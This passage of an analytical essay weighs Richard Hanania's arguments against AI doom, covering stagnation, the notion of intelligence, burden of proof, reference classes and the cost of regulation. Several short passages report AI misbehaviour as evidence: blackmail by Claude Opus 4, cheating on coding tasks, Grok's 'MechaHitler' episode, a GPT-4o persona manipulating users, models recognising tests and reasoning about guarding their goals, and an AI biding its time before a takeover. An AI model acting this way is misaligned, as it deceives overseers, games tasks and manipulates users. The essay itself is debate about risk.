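Hanson would not disagree. He expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually and to be quite unlike us, so his 1% is not a p(doom). In 2026 a reader of his blog suggested that he had changed his mind about human-level AI, which he once thought was decades or centuries away. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that there was nothing about timescales in the post, so there is no good evidence that he has revised his forecast. He had written that AIs killing their human ancestors was "hardly something to expect". According to the same thread, to "expect" something means to give it more than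 a 50% chance, so his remark is much less reassuring than a 1% estimate.

### Research stagnates indefinitely (35%)

Hanania suggests that AI research might stall permanently, perhaps because developers run out of training data. Some readers who dismissed the rest of the list took this objection seriously, and one gave it 98.5%. The commenter offered to bet against it and asked Hanania to name the simplest problem that had a 35% chance of remaining unsolved in ten years. The commenter said developers could generate artificial data and use reinforcement learning, which doesn't need human writing.

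Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, and progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to the months when models began to reason at length before answering, and when developers used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Three of the research group's four measures show the acceleration. Progress continued at a steady rate on the fourth, which tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools.

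METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete about half the time. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new figures, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

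Later results show no slowdown. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. A shortage of data should appear first in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

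Progress could still stop for some other reason. But Hanania needs it to stop permanently before AI becomes dangerous, and there is less room for that now than when he wrote. A halt in time would prevent extinction by superintelligence, so this objection comes closer than most to meeting the requirements of his arithmetic.

### "Intelligence" is a confused notion (35%)

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Hanania suspects that metaphors drawn from *g* have misled people into treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Pinker agrees, describing intelligence in Popular Science as "a contraption of gadgets", each containing knowledge about a particular domain. He argues that gaining more knowledge requires testing ideas against the world, which faster computing can't replace.

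Hanson makes his version of the objection in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 parody that Hanania lists among Hanson's main writings on AI. Hanson imagines someone finding a general theory of betterness and using it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, until they could conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, he argues, because "better" covers many separate improvements with no single secret behind them. He thinks "intelligence" may be much the same sort of word.

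The commenter argues that human talent for abstract mathematics, programming and accounting must come from some more general ability. None of these skills helped anyone survive in prehistory, so evolution is unlikely to have produced a separate ability for each.

AI has become much more general than Pinker expected. In 2018 he called each system an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems outside its purpose, but a single model can now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject. He still has a point that AI's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI suggests that its fourth measure showed no acceleration because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of problem, as one would expect if abilities were partly separate.

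But an AI with separate gadgets for programming, persuasion and engineering could be as dangerous as one with a single general faculty. The objection rules out extinction only if a takeover needs some ability that developers can't train, and neither Pinker nor Hanania names one.

### Which figures to change

A reader in late 2026 has most reason to lower Hanania's two largest figures, the 35% for stagnation and the 35% for a confused idea of intelligence. The stagnation figure should fall more than the other, because the evidence against stagnation is direct. The 25% for power-seeking should also fall somewhat, as should the 10% for morality, which had little support to begin with. The figures for trade and for rivalry between AIs can stay where they are, because little new evidence bears on them. Diminishing returns can also stay near 25%, since high scores in mathematics are weak evidence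 of how far intelligence alone would go in a war or a factory.

The probability that alignment is easy is difficult to estimate because it depends on what "easy" means. If it means what Hanania wrote, that alignment is a "relatively trivial" problem that common sense would solve, Mythos 5 is a reason to put the probability below 30%. If it means that ordinary engineering will be enough, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is a reason to put it above 30%. How far above depends on whether the newest models behave as well when they don't suspect they are being tested.

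## Burden of proof, policy and Hanania's later views

Hanania's last argument, which does not depend on the eight figures, is that whoever tells an "elaborate story" must show that it is plausible. He compares AI doom with the belief that aliens have visited Earth, which requires accepting at least five things. The first four are that superintelligent aliens exist, that they want to come here, that physics allows the trip, and that they consider it worthwhile. The fifth, which Hanania finds the funniest, is that aliens who can travel between stars are so clumsy that they keep leaving evidence behind, but never anything better than a grainy photograph.

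Hanania's argument about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no other civilisation has contacted us in such a vast universe, has a similar problem. He argues that even infinitely many civilisations would not make contact likely, because they would be very far away and a visit or message could fail in infinitely many ways. But the number of attempts matters too. If ten million civilisations each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of reaching us, contact would be almost certain. A large number helps less when every attempt faces the same obstacle, such as distance. Likewise, an AI takeover that is unlikely for any one system becomes more likely as people build more systems, unless something stops them all.

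### Elaborate stories and science fiction

Hanania's comparison combines three claims: that detailed stories are improbable, that resemblance to fiction counts against a forecast, and that doubters don't have to say where a forecast goes wrong.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about a fictional AI called Sable, and the chance that events will follow that story exactly is practically zero. But Yudkowsky and Soares are forecasting the ending, which many other stories share, just as a chess player can expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing the moves. Only the details that every version needs count against the forecast. The basic argument for doom needs four of these and the argument for alien visits needs five, so the two differ mainly in what the steps are, not in how many there are. Companies are openly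 trying to build superintelligence, while nobody has good evidence that aliens are on their way. The case for doom also has no counterpart to the claim that the aliens are clumsy, which is there to explain why a visit that has supposedly already happened left such poor evidence.

A prediction's resemblance to fiction is a reason for suspicion if someone got the idea from fiction, because novelists choose disasters for excitement rather than accuracy. Otherwise it is weak evidence against the prediction, because many true forecasts would once have sounded like fiction. Bentham's Bulldog makes this point in *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, had dismissed AI risk as science fiction after the journalist Garrison Lovely urged socialists to care about the long-term future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nuclear war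 and five degrees of warming also sound like science fiction, as ChatGPT would have when his parents were children. He adds that if most astronomers expected aliens with unpredictable goals to arrive in fifty years, it would make sense to worry about them.

That reply relies heavily on expert opinion, and Bentham's Bulldog overstates the risk experts see. He says the average expert sees a 10% risk of AI wiping us out, but the survey result he quotes is 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. His point about fiction does not depend on the higher number.

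Hanania also expects AI to be a "massive boon for humanity" if it doesn't destroy us, which is another familiar science-fiction plot. One of his readers wrote that the future would be science-fictional either way and that people were "just arguing over the subgenre".

Hanania is right that people can doubt a novel's plot will come true without having to refute it. But doomers have given reasons for their forecast, and he asks only that they show it is plausible. He grants that it is by giving it a 12% chance. A burden of proof is also less useful for making a decision than for judging a debate. A court can acquit someone who is probably guilty, but a government deciding how much to spend on a danger needs to know how likely the danger is. The government could just as easily require AI companies to prove that their products are safe.

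### Asking for evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a more precise demand than Hanania does. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about existing AIs. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial stake in the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences. In their online appendix, they give six kinds of evidence, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The Mechanize founders answer that humans do all these things, so the evidence fits human drives better than alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. AI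 could be hiding its motives, they say, but a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be hiding poison in them, and nobody believes that without specific evidence.

S.K., a LessWrong user, answers the essay passage by passage. S.K. argues that it is hard to attribute GPT-4o's behavior to a human drive when it developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. Grok misbehaved without an elaborate trick, S.K. adds, since it had apparently been instructed only not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, given what Germans did under the Nazis. S.K.'s explanation for why AIs have not plotted to take over is that no current AI could succeed or survive without people, so none would gain by trying.

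S.K.'s explanation for the missing plots is reasonable, but it means part of the complaint is correct. If AIs will behave well until they can win, their good behaviour today cannot count as evidence against the theory. Researchers can still look for signs that a model is able to wait, such as recognising tests or reasoning about how to protect its goals, and in 2026 they found both. The attacks by Mythos 5 fit the Mechanize founders' view better, because the model was trying to complete a hacking task and the founders already accept that future AIs may cheat to score well on tasks.

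The two sides disagree most about how many chances people will get to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. The Mechanize founders expect a long period between those two stages. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and argue that AIs with that much power would reveal problems while people could still fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. The founders reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. They cite the fact that language models have become much easier to control from one version to the next. This is good evidence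 about faults developers can see, but much weaker evidence about faults a model has learned to hide.

### The record of past technologies

A reader objected that Hanania's method could prove doom just as easily. Someone, apparently Hanania, since others treated the writer as the essay's author, answered that no technology has ever killed us all "or even really come close in recorded history" and that nearly every technology has been good. Given two equally plausible arguments, he said, he would choose the one that would have been right at every point in history.

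Another reader called this survivorship bias. A species can look back on its history only if it has survived, so it will never find its own extinction there, however great the danger was. This weakens the first half of Hanania's claim but not the second, because people survive near misses and can record them. Nuclear weapons are the difficult case for the second half. The Cuban missile crisis came close enough to catastrophe to count against a perfect record, even though it did not threaten to kill literally everyone.

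In the essay, Hanania says it is hard to think of many technologies that people used voluntarily and that left the world worse off. A commenter offered weapons, CFCs, asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes as counterexamples, and noted that in most of these cases the people harmed were not the ones using the product. Governments eventually banned or restricted many of these products, so technology's good record is partly due to regulation.

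Scott Alexander had already criticised this kind of reasoning in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would conclude it was safe just because they didn't know what to expect. Past cases do not settle the matter, because the answer depends on which cases someone chooses to count (the reference class). Alexander imagines one person counting a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed humanity. Another counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species in the human family succeeded an earlier one, and says the new species wiped out the old one every time.

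These answers are far apart under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Even the reassuring record, that of the inventions, leaves a risk of 1/102, or about 1%, while the species record gives 13/14, or about 93%.

Neither set of cases is a close match. *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and a species can disappear by evolving into its successor rather than being killed off. But one of Hanania's commenters gave a good reason not to treat AI as just another invention. Most earlier machines did things humans are bad at, such as heavy lifting or long calculations, while AI competes with the one ability in which humans far surpass every other animal.

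In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend comparing AI to past inventions. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but reject treating it like a separate species. Whether they are right depends on how independently AI will act, which a count of past inventions cannot settle. Rationalists call disputes over which comparison to use "reference class tennis", and Alexander says they are unwinnable and best avoided.

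### What a 4% risk justifies

Hanania applauds doomers who take programming jobs and look for "narrow technical fixes", but he does not want them "lobbying for government control over the industry". He fears they could delay a better future indefinitely, and cites nuclear power as a precedent. He adds that delay could also be fatal, because if people stay as stupid as they are now, they might die in a nuclear war or from a superbug.

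The reader who would not board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing was assuming that staying at home costs little. Hanania thinks it costs a great deal. A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 4% chance of a preventable extinction means 320 million expected deaths. Suppose regulation removes a share r of that risk but delays advanced AI by T years, and AI would have saved L lives in each of those years. Counting only the lives of people alive today, regulation is worthwhile if

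r × 320 million > T × L

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one in twenty of those deaths, L would be 3 million.

| Share of risk removed | Delay | Expected lives saved by regulation | Lives lost to delay | Regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 32 million | 6 million | Yes |
| 10% | 20 years | 32 million | 60 million | No |
| 1% | 2 years | 3.2 million | 6 million | No |
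| 50% | 20 years | 160 million | 60 million | Yes |

Every row uses the same 4%. Hanania and his critics could agree on that figure and still disagree about regulation, because he fears a very long delay, whereas they assume that regulation would work and that a delay would be bearable. Neither side gives a value for r, T or L.

If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than any ordinary delay, so Hanania's case depends on his point that AI could reduce other risks, such as superbugs and nuclear war. Removing a tenth of the 4% lowers the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would cancel that out if AI would have reduced the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.04 points a year. AI might do that, but it might also increase the risk by helping someone make a superbug.

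Technical research causes little delay, so it passes this test with almost any figures, and both sides support it. Hanania's objection to lobbying is harder to reconcile with his own estimate. Lobbyists try to change politics, and if they removed the political obstacle he assumes, the preventable risk would rise to about 7%, or nearly 580 million expected deaths.

Lobbying could also backfire. One commenter argued that several companies now have models of similar ability, and that regulation would concentrate power in a single AI, which many doomers fear. Amodei thinks sensational warnings helped to polarise the debate over AI risk, and that this led to gridlock. If either is right, r would be smaller than the lobbyists hope, and if the commenter is right, it could be negative.

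Nuclear power is a mixed precedent for AI. Public fear slowed it in many countries, but France came to get most of its electricity from reactors. If AI follows the same pattern, strict rules in one country would neither delay it everywhere nor remove much of the risk.

That is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want international action. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, they propose a coalition that would destroy rogue data centres, with air strikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. Such a plan might remove a large share of the risk from AI, but the calculation would have to include the wars it could start.

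The Sanders bill is milder, but it could also do substantial harm. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly officials wrote the rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, people would lose benefits they have now as well as future ones.

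Someone who finds the extinction scenario far-fetched may still want strict AI regulation for other reasons. Robinson's magazine published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which warns of many other catastrophic harms and objects to giving private companies so much power over the future.

### Hanania's later statements

Hanania used to be more alarmed about AI than the essay suggests. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in *Links and Best of Twitter, 12/9* that he was "considering dropping everything else to work on this topic". Around the time of his 2023 interview with Hanson, he published an email exchange with Pinker, *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, and said talking to the two men had shifted his views "quite a bit". He gave no probability on either occasion, so it is unclear how far his estimate had moved by the time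 he wrote the essay.

There is no documented change in Hanania's 12% and 4% estimates or in his opposition to lobbying, and no known statement from him on Yudkowsky and Soares's book or the Sanders bill. His views may still have changed.

Hanania has kept writing about other subjects, including Iran, Dostoevsky and housing in Texas in spring 2026. That April, in *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*, which introduces a column he wrote for The Boston Globe, he argued that writers may let AI compose their prose if they disclose it. He had used AI only to check his spelling and grammar, partly because he writes quickly and well enough without it. His argument is about what today's tools are good for, and someone could accept it whatever their p(doom).
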